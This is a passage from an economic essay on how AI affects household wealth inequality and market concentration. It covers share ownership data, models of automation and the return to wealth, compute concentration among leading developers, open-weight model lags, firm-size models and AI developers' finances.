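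## Who owns the firms, and what does AI do to household wealth?

If an insurer's owners keep A$6.6 million of the gain from AI after pay rises, the effect on inequality depends on which households own the insurer.

### Who owns American shares

The richest 1 per cent of American households hold 32.5 per cent of the country's household wealth, and the bottom half hold 2.3 per cent. The 32.5 per cent figure is the highest since Federal Reserve records began in 1989, according to Beren's *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (2026). Share ownership is even more concentrated. *AI wealth effect* (Peck and Phillips, 2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the top 1 per cent held 51 per cent of shares and mutual funds, while the bottom half held less than 1 per cent.

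Wealth also differs widely within the top 1 per cent. Osmonbekov (2026), in *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*, calculates that households in the top 0.1 per cent have an average of $204 million, 7.7 times the average for the rest of the top 1 per cent. That ratio was 6.2 at the end of 2019 and is now the highest on record. The 136,779 households in the top 0.1 per cent own nearly as much in shares and funds ($16.2 trillion) as the other nine-tenths of the top 1 per cent ($16.7 trillion).

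| Share of the US total | Top 0.1% of households | Next 0.9% |
|---|---|---|
| All household wealth | 15% | 17.5% |
| Shares and mutual funds | 25% | 26% |
| Defined-contribution pensions | 1.2% | 10.6% |
| Defined-benefit pensions | 1.6% | 5.0% |

The pension figures are for the first quarter of 2026 and come from data series such as the Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements Held by the 99th to 99.9th* (2026) and its counterpart for the top 0.1 per cent. In a defined-contribution pension, savers own a pot of investments, so they gain if the pot includes Nvidia shares and the price rises. The top 1 per cent hold only about 12 per cent of the total value of these pots, so company ownership is spread much more equally through them than through direct shareholding. Federal Reserve figures for the same two groups show that the top 1 per cent hold an even smaller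 share of defined-benefit pensions, but those pensions pay a promised amount, so their members don't usually get richer when AI shares go up.

Differences in what the rich own help explain why some of them have pulled ahead. The top 0.1 per cent keep more than half of their assets in shares and funds. The rest of the top 1 per cent hold $4.7 trillion in property, against nearly $2 trillion for the top 0.1 per cent, and house prices have risen more slowly than share prices. The economist Eric Zwick told Osmonbekov that this looks more like the result of recent economic shocks than a deep structural change.

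Barr's figure of 59 per cent for the top tenth of households looks too low, since other figures based on the same Federal Reserve data imply about 68 per cent. Ensign and Lahart (2026), in *The Gap Between the Rich and the Very, Very Rich*, report that the bottom half's wealth has grown faster in percentage terms than any other group's since the end of 2019, thanks to rising home values and pandemic relief. Its share of the total must therefore have risen, though from a very low level.

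Britain has a similar pattern. In *AI Adoption and Inequality*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025) studied a survey of 28,588 British workers. The highest-paid had by far the most wealth, and they kept a larger part of it in assets that AI might make more valuable, such as company shares. Lower-paid workers' wealth was mostly in safer forms such as homes, cash and defined-benefit pensions.

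### What a 10 per cent rise in shares is worth

Lichtenberg reports figures from the bank Morgan Stanley that compare what American households own in shares with what they earn from work. The households are sorted by earnings instead of wealth.

| | Bottom two-fifths of earners | Top fifth of earners |
|---|---|---|
| Value of shares | $1.7 trillion | $49.8 trillion |
| Labour income in a year | $1.8 trillion | $8.3 trillion |
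| Gain if shares rise by 10% | $0.17 trillion | $4.98 trillion |
| Gain as a share of a year's labour income | 9% | 60% |

The top fifth of households would gain 29 times as much as the bottom two-fifths, although the top fifth earns less than five times as much from work. Because the bottom two-fifths contain twice as many households, the average household in the top fifth would gain nearly 60 times as much. Many households in the lower group own no shares and would gain nothing.

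Age explains part of this gap. Households headed by someone over 55 hold 79 per cent of shares and funds, and many of them have been saving for retirement for decades. But age can't explain most of the concentration, because the bottom half of households by wealth also includes many older people and holds almost no shares.

Shares also work as insurance for the people whose jobs are most exposed to AI. Median pay is $97,000 in highly exposed occupations and $46,000 in the least exposed ones. Morgan Stanley calculates that a top-earning household needs its shares to rise by 4 per cent to make up for a 1 per cent fall in its labour income. For the average household in the top fifth, a 4 per cent rise is worth about 24 per cent of a year's pay, enough to cover a 1 per cent pay cut for about 24 years. For the bottom two-fifths, the same rise would cover a 1 per cent cut for less than four years.

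### How much of the gain comes from AI?

Shares account for most of the recent increase in wealth at the very top. The wealth of the top 0.1 per cent rose by about $2.6 trillion in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Net Worth Held by the Top 0.1%* (2026). Shares and mutual funds accounted for $2.0 trillion, or 78 per cent, of that rise. Between the first and second quarters, their shares gained nearly $3 trillion more, almost all of the increase in their wealth.

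It is harder to tell how much of this came from AI. Morgan Stanley expects AI-related companies to produce nearly 40 per cent of earnings growth at large American companies in 2026 and 2027. If AI also accounted for 40 per cent of the rise in share values, it produced about $0.8 trillion, or 31 per cent (0.78 × 0.4), of what the top 0.1 per cent gained in the year to early 2026.

The consultancy Oxford Economics produced a similar estimate in January 2026. It found that AI had raised American households' wealth by more than 7 per cent, mostly for high earners, as Pringle reports in *Get used to the K-shaped economy* (2026). Total household wealth was then roughly $173 trillion, so the increase would be about $11 trillion. If households gained in proportion to the shares they own, the top 0.1 per cent got about a quarter of the increase, or $2.8 trillion. That would be 24 per cent of the $11.7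 trillion this group gained between the end of 2019 and early 2026.

AI might therefore explain between a quarter and a third of the gains at the top, but the true figure could be well outside that range. Share prices depend on profits that investors expect many years from now, so AI may matter more to prices than to the next two years' earnings. The Federal Reserve assumes that every group holds the same mix of shares, so its data can't show whether the richest households hold proportionally more AI shares than other shareholders. If the top 0.1 per cent includes many founders of AI companies, both calculations underestimate AI's contribution to its wealth. The data also don't follow the same households over time, so some of the increase comes from newly rich people replacing others in the group.

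### Paper gains

Most of these gains are not income. Households' shareholdings, including those in funds and some pensions, rose from $63 trillion to $74 trillion in the second quarter of 2026. That increase was about 42 times Nvidia's annual profit at its latest rate. It came from investors raising their estimates of companies' future earnings, not from a comparable rise in earnings during those three months. Companies may not earn that much if AI investments fail.

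Peck and Phillips cite Federal Reserve research that found each extra dollar of share wealth raises spending by about a penny, partly because rich households own most of the shares. At that rate, an $11 trillion gain would add about $110 billion in spending. Even so, Krishna Guha of the investment bank Evercore ISI estimates that rising wealth now drives half of the growth in American consumption.

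A measure of income that leaves out unrealised gains will show a much smaller effect from AI than a measure of wealth does. Both are valid, because a household whose shares have doubled can sell some to pay for a house or leave them to its children, but until it sells, the shares add only their dividends and whatever it can borrow against them to what it can spend. Shares made up a record 33 per cent of household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27 per cent at the peak of the dot-com boom in early 2000 (Axios, *Stocks drive record share of American wealth*, 2026). The same fall in share prices would therefore reduce household wealth by a larger proportion than in 2000, and the wealthiest households would bear most of the loss.

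### Founders, staff and early investors

Ordinary savers can buy shares in Google or Nvidia, but they have had few ways to invest directly in private AI developers. When a private developer becomes more valuable, the gains go to its founders, its early investors, any staff paid partly in shares, and companies that have invested in it. Amazon's stake in Anthropic, for example, gives Amazon shareholders a small indirect claim on Anthropic's profits.

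A stock market listing lets the public buy shares but may give them little control. Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) reports that, under the filing, a trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock. On almost everything else, a single share that the seven co-founders hold through a company carries 50.1 per cent of the vote.

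The founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which they can do without losing that vote. If they owned 10 per cent of the company between them, the donation would cut their share of any dividends from 10 per cent to 2 per cent but leave them with just as many votes. Wealth statistics would show them becoming much poorer, though their power over the company would be unchanged. Such statistics therefore show who will get the money from AI, but they are a poor guide to who makes the decisions.

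### How automation can raise the return to wealth

The figures so far show who gains when share prices rise, but not whether a technology can keep raising the return on wealth. In the model in *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022), automation does so. The paper applies the model to the automation of routine work in the United States between 1980 and 2014, before generative AI, but the same mechanism could apply to any technology that increases capital's share of income.

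In many textbook models, automation can't raise the return to wealth for long. A higher return encourages people to save, and their savings pay for more machines until the return falls back to its old level. In the long run, workers get all the productivity gains.

Moll and colleagues change this by assuming that 4.5 per cent of households lose all their wealth each year. This stands for the many ways in which fortunes disappear, such as a failed business or an heir who spends everything. Because households keep losing wealth, saving never fully catches up with the demand for machines, and the return stays higher. In the simplest version of the model, it is:

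$$r = \rho + p\,\lambda\,k$$

Here r is the return to wealth, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future and p is the chance of losing everything in a year. k is capital's share of income after depreciation, and λ, set at 2, measures how much people dislike uneven spending over time. If automation raises k by 10 percentage points, the return rises by 0.9 points (0.045 × 2 × 10).

A higher return also makes wealth more unequal, because fortunes grow faster before they disappear. A household's wealth, including the value of its future pay, grows by (r − ρ)/λ a year. Dividing this by the chance of losing everything gives the tail index, which measures inequality among the rich:

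$$\text{tail index} = \frac{(r-\rho)/\lambda}{p} = k$$

Inequality at the top therefore rises one for one with capital's share of income. The index was about 0.54 for American incomes in 1980. At that level, a household at the threshold of the top 0.1 per cent has about 3.5 times (10^0.54) the income of one at the threshold of the top 1 per cent.

The simple version of the model produces an index of only about 0.2, so Moll and colleagues let households differ in what they invest in. In the full model, 6.6 per cent of households can invest in risky businesses and everyone else holds safe bonds. The investors borrow from the others and own about $1.30 of business capital for every dollar of their own wealth. Automation raises the return on businesses much more than the return on bonds, so most of the benefit goes to people who already invest in businesses.

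In the model, capital's share of income before depreciation rises from 34.5 to 42.8 per cent, as it did in the data. The tail index rises from 0.54 to 0.65, roughly 70 per cent of the actual increase. At 0.65, a household at the edge of the top 0.1 per cent has about 4.5 times the income of one at the edge of the top 1 per cent. Income rises by about 55 per cent for the top 0.1 per cent and falls by 5 to 10 per cent for households in the bottom half. When Moll and colleagues run a textbook version in which saving does catch up, incomes rise by 10 to 18 per cent for everyone.

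Wages fall for most workers in the full model partly because this kind of automation adds little to productivity. Any productivity gain has to go either to workers or to the owners of capital:

$$\text{productivity growth} = (1-\alpha)\times\text{wage growth} + \alpha\times\text{growth in capital's rental price}$$

α is capital's share before depreciation, 34.5 per cent at the start. Suppose productivity rises by 2.5 per cent and the rental price of capital by 10 per cent. Owners receive about 3.5 per cent (0.345 × 10), which is more than the entire gain, so average wages have to fall. If AI raised productivity by 10 per cent and the rental price rose by the same amount, average wages could rise by 10 per cent as well. Falling wages are therefore not an inevitable result of a higher return to wealth.

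The 70 per cent figure also depends on attributing the whole fall in the labour share to automation, which Moll and colleagues do as a thought experiment. They acknowledge other causes, such as companies' growing power to charge high prices. They also estimate that the return on rich investors' wealth has risen by between 0.5 and 2 percentage points since 1980, which gives the mechanism some independent support. But part of that increase came from lower interest rates, which help people who invest with borrowed money.

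The model is less useful for explaining the past few years. Large changes at the top of the wealth distribution take far longer in the model than they did in the real economy. The model also leaves out changes in share prices, which have been the main source of recent gains.

### Narrower pay gaps, wider wealth gaps

Rockall and colleagues use the same kind of model to study AI in Britain. AI differs from older automation mainly in whose work it replaces. About 60 per cent of British workers at the 90th percentile of income are in occupations where AI could do a large share of the tasks, compared with 15 per cent at the 10th percentile. Nearly half of the lowest-paid workers were exposed to older automation, compared with fewer than a fifth of the highest-paid.

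In the model, the average wage in an occupation is:

$$w = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,\eta\,Y}{L}$$

α is now the share of the occupation's tasks that capital does, η is the occupation's weight in the economy, Y is total output and L is the number of workers. Suppose AI raises α from 0.35 to 0.50 for lawyers and leaves it unchanged for cleaners, while total output rises by 10 per cent. Lawyers' pay falls by about 15 per cent (0.50/0.65 × 1.10 is 0.85), and cleaners' pay rises by 10 per cent. The gap between them narrows, but the money lawyers lose goes mainly to the owners of capital, who include many lawyers.

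The forecast covers 2014 to 2048. Nobody knows how much AI will raise capital's share of income, so Rockall and colleagues start by assuming a rise of 5.5 percentage points, the same as the rise they attribute to automation between 1980 and 2014. The table gives Gini coefficients on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Scenario | Capital's share of income | Wage Gini | Wealth Gini | Output | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
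| Older automation | +5.5 | +2.05 | +6.89 | +9.6% | +0.2% |
| AI replaces tasks | +5.5 | −1.73 | +7.18 | +10.6% | +0.2% |
| AI also makes some workers' remaining tasks more valuable | +5.5 | −0.22 | +7.16 | +10.6% | +0.2% |
| The same, with extra productivity gains | +5.5 | −0.22 | +7.16 | +12.2% | +1.6% |
| AI replaces tasks, and firms choose how much to adopt | +10.2 | −3.91 | +13.67 | +20.7% | −0.5% |

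AI narrows pay gaps in every scenario, though hardly at all when it also helps the workers it affects. High earners do jobs that AI seems particularly likely to complement, such as jobs with a lot of responsibility or contact with people, so they may keep much of their advantage. Even when AI replaces their tasks, the best-paid workers' total income rises, because their investment income grows by more than their pay falls.

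In the last scenario, firms adopt AI only when it saves more in wages than it costs, rather than wherever it can do the work. The cost falls by 80 per cent over the period, as the price of industrial robots did. Replacing a lawyer's work saves more than replacing a cleaner's, so firms adopt much more AI than they did older automation. Output grows twice as much as in the basic AI scenario, but the average wage falls slightly and the wealth Gini rises by nearly 14 points.

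The effect on wealth inequality depends much more on how far capital's share of income rises than on whose jobs AI affects. In all five scenarios, the wealth Gini rises by 1.25 to 1.34 points for each percentage point increase in capital's share. Older automation and AI affect very different workers, but both raise wealth inequality by nearly the same amount when capital's share rises by 5.5 points. If capital's share didn't rise, this mechanism would give little reason to expect wealth to become more unequal. The 7-point increase in the Gini therefore depends on the assumption that AI shifts as much income to capital as older automation did, and is not independent evidence that it will.

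The results also call for caution because the model assumes that workers can't change occupation or lose their jobs, and that AI doesn't create new kinds of work. The survey sample excludes self-employed people and business owners, which leaves out most founders. Like Moll and colleagues' model, this one treats capital as a single asset, so it can't show whether the owner of an AI developer will do better than the owner of a warehouse.

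### The case that AI won't greatly increase inequality

Robert Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, thinks such fears are greatly exaggerated. Atkinson (2026), in *No, AI Will Not Skyrocket Income Inequality*, argues that AI developers won't capture most of the economy's gains because they sell a tool to other companies and have to compete for customers. Hotels, insurers and carmakers will still exist and will buy AI from whichever supplier offers the best deal. He also rejects the idea that AI will do all jobs, since people will still want nurses, plumbers and kindergarten teachers. Where AI does replace workers, prices should fall and people will spend the savings on other things, which will create new jobs.

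Atkinson adds that if AI eliminated half of high-paid jobs, such as those of lawyers and consultants, inequality would fall because fewer people would have high incomes and everyone else would pay less for their services. Atkinson attributes the highest incomes to markets where a few winners take most of the money, such as professional sport and hedge funds, and says AI won't change that.

The argument about competition is a good reason to doubt the most extreme forecasts. The price of AI's output has fallen quickly, as it should under competition. But AI suppliers don't need to capture most of the economy's gains to make wealth more unequal, because share prices reflect many years of expected profit. If investors pay 25 times a company's annual profit for its shares, an extra $100 billion of profit a year adds $2.5 trillion to shareholders' wealth. At current rates of ownership, about half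 of the gain to American households would go to the top 1 per cent.

Rockall and colleagues give some support to the argument about lawyers. Their model also predicts that AI will narrow pay gaps by replacing high-paid work, but it predicts more unequal wealth too, which Atkinson doesn't discuss. It is also unclear why AI would leave winner-take-all markets unchanged, since it has created a new one in which a few founders and early investors can become extremely rich.

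Wealth data don't capture Atkinson's point about prices. If AI makes a service cheaper or better, customers gain even if they own no shares, but the gain doesn't appear on their balance sheets. This could matter a lot to poorer households. The average household in the bottom half owns less than about $9,400 in shares and mutual funds, so a 10 per cent rise in their value would give it less than about $940. A free AI tutor or legal adviser worth $20 a month to that household would match that gain in under four years. The average household in the top 0.1 per cent might not need the free adviser, but would gain nearly $12 million from the same rise in shares.

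How much of this benefit reaches customers is uncertain. American companies' price rises in the second quarter of 2026 suggest that they haven't passed on many savings. Free services are also hard to value because they have no price. A household could be better off because of AI while its share of the country's wealth falls, and the Federal Reserve's figures would record only the fall.

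## Will the concentration last?

AI will keep adding to shareholders' wealth only if AI companies keep earning large profits. Barr describes two extremes without predicting either. In one, competition makes AI a cheap commodity, and start-ups can use the best systems as easily as large companies. In the other, a few AI firms dominate the market and most of the returns go to their owners.

### Why there may be room for only a few developers

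*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) argues that the costs of AI favour a small number of developers. Training a model is a large fixed cost, which favours developers with many customers. The computing alone for training Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost about $130 million. The same model can check computer code, plan a holiday or give health advice, so its developer can spread the cost over many industries.

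Spending on compute for leading models has grown about threefold a year. Unless the market grows as fast, it can support fewer developers. Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year on AI models, running the models costs half of that, and each developer has to spend $10 billion a year on training. The other $50 billion can cover training for five developers. If the market doubles while the cost of training triples, it can support only three. If the market quadruples instead, it can support six. Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether the market or the cost of training will grow faster.

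They compare AI with the online platforms of the early 2000s. Many companies entered those markets and lost money for years, until a few survivors could charge monopoly prices. Network effects contributed to this, since a social network becomes more useful as more people join. AI models have much weaker network effects, because a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else signs up. But people are slow to switch products, as the experiment with Google and Bing users showed, and that could still protect a leader.

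In November 2024, when Korinek and Vipra were writing, the market was fiercely competitive. Sixteen developers had overtaken the original GPT-4, and xAI had a model in the top three 17 months after the company was founded. In blind comparisons, the top-ranked model had only a 57.7 per cent chance of beating the fourth. Prices barely covered the cost of running the models. This is close to Bertrand competition, in which companies with nearly identical products undercut each other until the price only covers the cost of serving one more customer. That leaves nothing to pay for training, so it can't continue unless investors keep covering the losses. The market could therefore still shrink to fewer companies.

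Moggi goes further and argues that concentration is built into the way AI develops. Progress has come mainly from larger models, more data and more computing power, which favours companies that already have a lot of capital. The rise of xAI shows that this advantage doesn't always keep newcomers out, though few could spend as much as xAI did.

### What if AI speeds up AI research?

Korinek and Vipra also describe an "intelligence feedback loop". If a developer's best model helps it build the next one, the leader could keep pulling further ahead. Suppose the leader is four months ahead of a competitor, and its better tools let it do in a year the research that would take the competitor 14 months. Its lead then grows by two months a year, or more if the tools keep improving.

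A competitor that can pay to use the leader's best model gets much of the same help, so the loop is strongest when the leader keeps that model to itself. The loop also weakens if each advance is harder to make than the last.

Even AI systems that do research quickly may have to wait for chips to test their ideas. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calls this the best objection to the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself without more hardware. If the objection is right, AI self-improvement gives less of an advantage to a developer with clever software and more to one with plenty of compute.

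### Could two companies use most of the world's compute?

Patel (2026), the founder of SemiAnalysis, argues in the interview *Dylan Patel* that Anthropic and OpenAI are on course to control most of the world's usable compute by 2028 because of how much they can earn from it. Compute costs them roughly $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, while Anthropic's revenue has reached as much as $50 million per megawatt. A company earning that much can pay double the usual price and still make money, so it can outbid one that earns $20 million per megawatt.

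Patel estimates that about a third of the compute coming online in 2026 is for these two companies. Continuing to take a third of new compute would never give them a majority, because their share of the total could not rise above a third. They had about 18 per cent of the world's working compute at the end of 2025. If the total grows 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI reported in November 2026, a third of the new supply would bring them to about 27 per cent by the end of 2026. To reach half by the end of 2028, they would then have to take about 54 per cent of everything added in 2027 and 2028. To reach half by the end of 2027, they would need about 64 per cent of the compute added that year. The forecast therefore depends on their share of new compute rising from about a third to more than half.

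Epoch AI gives a simpler illustration. It supposes that the two companies start with 20 per cent of the total and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

$$\text{share after } t \text{ years} = 20\% \times \left(\frac{4}{3}\right)^t$$

The share doubles in about 2.4 years and reaches 84 per cent after five, which Epoch AI rounds to 2.5 years and about 80 per cent. The result is very sensitive to the growth rates:

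| Two companies' yearly growth | World's yearly growth | Time for the share to double | Share after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 2.4 years | 47% |
| 4-fold | 2.6-fold | 1.6 years | 73% |
| 3-fold | 2.6-fold | 4.8 years | 31% |
| 3-fold | 3-fold | Never | 20% |

In the first case, the share would pass 100 per cent after about 5.6 years, so the pattern has to break before then. Once the two companies used nearly all the world's compute, their compute could grow only as fast as the total. Epoch AI calculates that the industry would have to more than double its investment every year to keep quadrupling the total. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, investment would exceed $8 trillion in 2030, or about a quarter of current US GDP.

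Other companies could break the pattern much sooner. Amazon, Google and Microsoft own many of the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic rent, and may want more of those chips for their own models. Google and Meta can also use chips to earn money from advertising. Nvidia has reason to avoid depending on a few very large customers. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel argues that Nvidia's chief executive is funding smaller cloud companies to keep the market from becoming too centralised.

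The two developers might also decide to buy less. According to Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that buying too much compute could bankrupt the company if revenue grew more slowly than expected. Anthropic nonetheless made $517 billion in compute deals in 11 months, according to a headline in The Information.

Even if the two companies held a majority of the world's compute, that wouldn't prove they had market power. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's argument that a market may become concentrated because efficient firms win customers. Two developers with half the world's chips could still compete hard on price, but their size would make it harder for anyone else to train a competing model.

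### A lead in compute fades quickly

A company has to keep buying chips to maintain its share of the world's computing power. If the world's total grows 2.6-fold a year, a company that starts with 10 per cent and buys nothing has 3.8 per cent after one year and 1.5 per cent after two. AI chips have also become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, so a competitor that waits three years can buy about 2.2 times as much computing power for the same money.

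This gives newcomers a chance, mainly those with a lot of money. xAI built some of the world's largest data centres within a few years, then rented one to Anthropic. Having the chips evidently didn't bring xAI enough customers to justify keeping all its data centres for its own use.

Smaller companies can rent chips instead of buying them. Some newer cloud companies have been promoting short-term rentals, according to The Information's *Nebius and CoreWeave Tout Short-Term Cloud Deals, While AWS Goes Long*. But in a shortage, the customers who earn the most from each chip push up the price for everyone. Epoch AI considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause of the roughly 30 per cent rise in rental prices in the first months of 2026.

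### Synthetic data favours companies with chips

Public web data has become harder to collect. Korinek and Vipra cite a study that found 79 per cent of American news sites blocked the programs OpenAI uses to copy web pages. Large technology companies also increasingly keep other developers from copying their sites. Google can train on material from YouTube, and Meta can train on material from Facebook and Instagram.

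Developers can get around some of these limits. In a talk published by Princeton University (2025), Korinek said a shortage of data was unlikely to be decisive, because developers could use synthetic data, train more efficiently or find other ways to improve models. One estimate made before GPT-5 came out was that synthetic data would make up about 70 per cent of the model's training data.

Synthetic data makes large archives less of an advantage, but producing it takes computing power, which favours companies with many chips. It also can't replace every kind of record. An AI model can write thousands of realistic reports of factory explosions, but an insurer can't use them to learn how often such explosions happen.

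Korinek and Vipra draw on the economist Joshua Gans's distinction between the data that trains a model and the data a model uses to do a particular job. Training data mainly affects whether a new developer can enter the market, while the second kind affects how good the service is. Licences and synthetic data could help a new company build an insurance model, but settling a claim would still require the policyholder's records, which the insurer holds.

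### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models are the most direct threat to leading developers' profits, because any cloud company can run them and compete on price. They trail the leading models by four months on Epoch AI's general index, up from about three months in October 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports longer lags of six to seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven months in a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated the cyber lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

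*How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions, but by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably a better guide. The same analysis finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model.

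A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in ability when models are improving quickly. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculates that the open-weight GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on an index of AI ability in June 2026, matched a closed model released only 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

Many customers may not need the best model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, although it attracted a lot of attention. But they think two newer open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and other tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. If so, a developer may have only a few months to charge a high price for a new ability.

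The price difference can be very large. In January 2025, Epoch AI found that R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. At that ratio, if an open-weight model charges $1 for a job and a closed one charges $30, the customer has to value the closed model's better work at least $29 more. That comparison is nearly two years old and covers only two models, so it is a poor guide to today's prices. Anthropic's high revenue per megawatt suggests that many customers would still pay extra for the best models in 2026.

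Open-weight models also depend on companies continuing to give them away. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta could afford to give Llama away because it earned its money from advertising, and that doing so let it attract users despite starting late. A company in that position might stop if it caught up with the leaders, or if training became too expensive. Although open-weight models may reduce developers' profits, cloud companies still earn money from running them.

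### Does AI help firms copy know-how or centralise it?

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planning couldn't work, because much of what people know is local and hard to pass on. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) suggest that AI weakens this argument, for both economies and firms. One of their examples is a café manager who learns what the neighbourhood likes to eat. If only the manager can have this knowledge, it makes sense for them to own the café, since owners have more reason to keep learning. But if AI can extract the same knowledge from sales records, a head office could own and coordinate all the cafés.

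In their model with two managers, central ownership is better if:

$$\lambda > 1 + 3\alpha$$

λ is how many times more valuable a manager's effort becomes when head office runs the cafés together, and α is the share of that effort's value a manager could get without head office. If α is 0.1, central ownership is better whenever coordination makes a manager's effort more than 30 per cent more valuable. It may also be better below that level, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

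Head office also has to keep track of what is happening in each café. With N cafés, of which it can follow K, the condition becomes:

$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1+\frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right)$$

Suppose a chain has ten cafés, α is 0.1 and λ is 1.5. If head office can follow only five cafés, λ would have to exceed 2.24, so the condition fails. If AI lets it follow all ten, the threshold drops to 1.12 and the condition holds.

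Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms and more concentrated industries as a result. Their evidence comes mostly from earlier technology. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell its shops when to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart connected its stores to head office by satellite, and central managers chose what each store sold. Single-shop businesses' share of American retail sales and employment fell from about half in 1977 to a third in 2007. But chains had other advantages, such as buying in bulk, so information technology did not cause all of this decline.

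Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that AI could also have the opposite effect. If head office's knowledge becomes easy to pass on, a local owner may be able to manage without head office. An independent café could buy software that plans its baking as well as a chain would. People may also keep an advantage in rare situations, which AI has few examples to learn from.

The model has only one head office, so it can't show whether know-how held in software would also spread to competitors. If it did, AI could centralise decisions within firms while making competing firms more alike.

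Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, a paper from Google DeepMind, argue that the effect on firm size depends on what AI gets better at. More competent AI may make firms smaller, because a manager can do more with fewer people. AI that coordinates better can make them larger. In the paper's main example, the most productive firm size is:

$$m^* = \frac{1.75}{1-y} - 1$$

Here y measures how well a firm's members, human or AI, work together. The best size for a firm is 6 members when y is 0.75 and 34 when it is 0.95. If y is above 1, a larger firm is always more productive, and a giant AI firm can take over the market. Imas and colleagues cite 2025 research in which teams of AI agents failed on 41 to 87 per cent of tasks, which suggests that AI was well below that threshold then. They present their results as possible scenarios, not forecasts, and AI agents have improved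 since the 2025 research.

Another model finds limits to how much a manager can supervise. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, assumes that each worker takes up a fraction c of a manager's time, so the largest possible team is 1/c. AI reduces this cost:

$$c = f + \frac{c_0-f}{1+\gamma K}$$

c₀ is the cost without AI, K is the amount of AI, γ is how effective it is, and f covers decisions that always need the manager. If c₀ is 0.3, a manager can supervise about three people without AI. With γK at 10, the number rises to 37 if f is zero but only 12 if f is 0.06. However much AI the firm adds in the second case, it can never exceed about 17.

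A firm can still grow by hiring more managers, so this limits the size of teams more than the size of firms. It also affects managers' pay, because managers who need less time for the decisions AI can't take over end up with larger teams and earn more. In one of Farach's illustrations, the Gini coefficient for managers' pay is 0.279 after moderate AI adoption and eventually settles at 0.228. These values depend on assumptions about f, which nobody has measured. Farach does cite a study of more than 3,100 listed American firms, which found that they cut layers of management after adopting AI.

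### Will the owners make a profit?

AI developers' finances have improved quickly. In December 2025, an "optimistic" projection by Anthropic showed a loss of $5.2 billion for the year on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to Epoch AI. Patel says the company became profitable in the second quarter of 2026. That weakens the argument that developers can never earn back what they spend, but a few profitable months during a compute shortage don't show that the profits will last. If competition reduced revenue per megawatt from $50 million to $15 million, developers might have nothing left for staff and research.

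For the companies that own the chips, profits again depend on how long the equipment lasts. The Information cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, or $50 million per megawatt. At that cost, the owner would lose $10 million in value per megawatt each year if everything lasted five years, and nearly $17 million if it lasted three. Patel's figures for what developers pay, which appear to be annual, are between $10 million and $15 million. An owner could therefore lose money at those prices if the equipment lasted only three years, although buildings and power connections should last much longer than chips.

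Cloud companies are also using up their free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment. Epoch AI reports that investment now takes most of the hyperscalers' operating profits, leaving them less to fall back on if revenue disappoints. The Information's article argues that a shortage of capital has become the main obstacle to building more data centres. But Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) suggests, based on a case study of Anthropic, that money isn't an immediate obstacle for frontier developers. It identifies nearly $50 billion of debt for a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion.

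The largest part is $34.5 billion for Google's TPU chips. A separate company borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guarantees most of the debt:

| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| First senior part | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government debt | Yes |
| Second senior part | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
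| Junior part | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

Suppose Anthropic stopped paying when the company owed the full amount, and the used chips sold for $15 billion. The senior lenders would get that money, and Broadcom would have to pay them the other $15 billion. The junior lenders would lose everything. The losses would probably be smaller in practice, because the debt builds up gradually and Anthropic's payments reduce it. But the resale value of old chips still matters to lenders and suppliers as well as to cloud companies.

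Nvidia has made a similar but larger commitment of $100 billion in credit support for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio, according to The Information. These guarantees help developers get chips they couldn't afford on their own, but a supplier could lose sales and have to cover a customer's debts at the same time.

So far there is more evidence of a shortage of computing capacity than of a surplus. In April 2026, Axios reported that the industry wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand despite record investment. The later reports of unsold servers show how quickly that could change. Korinek warned in his talk that if larger models stopped bringing enough improvement, the returns might no longer justify the investment.

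### Railways and telecoms

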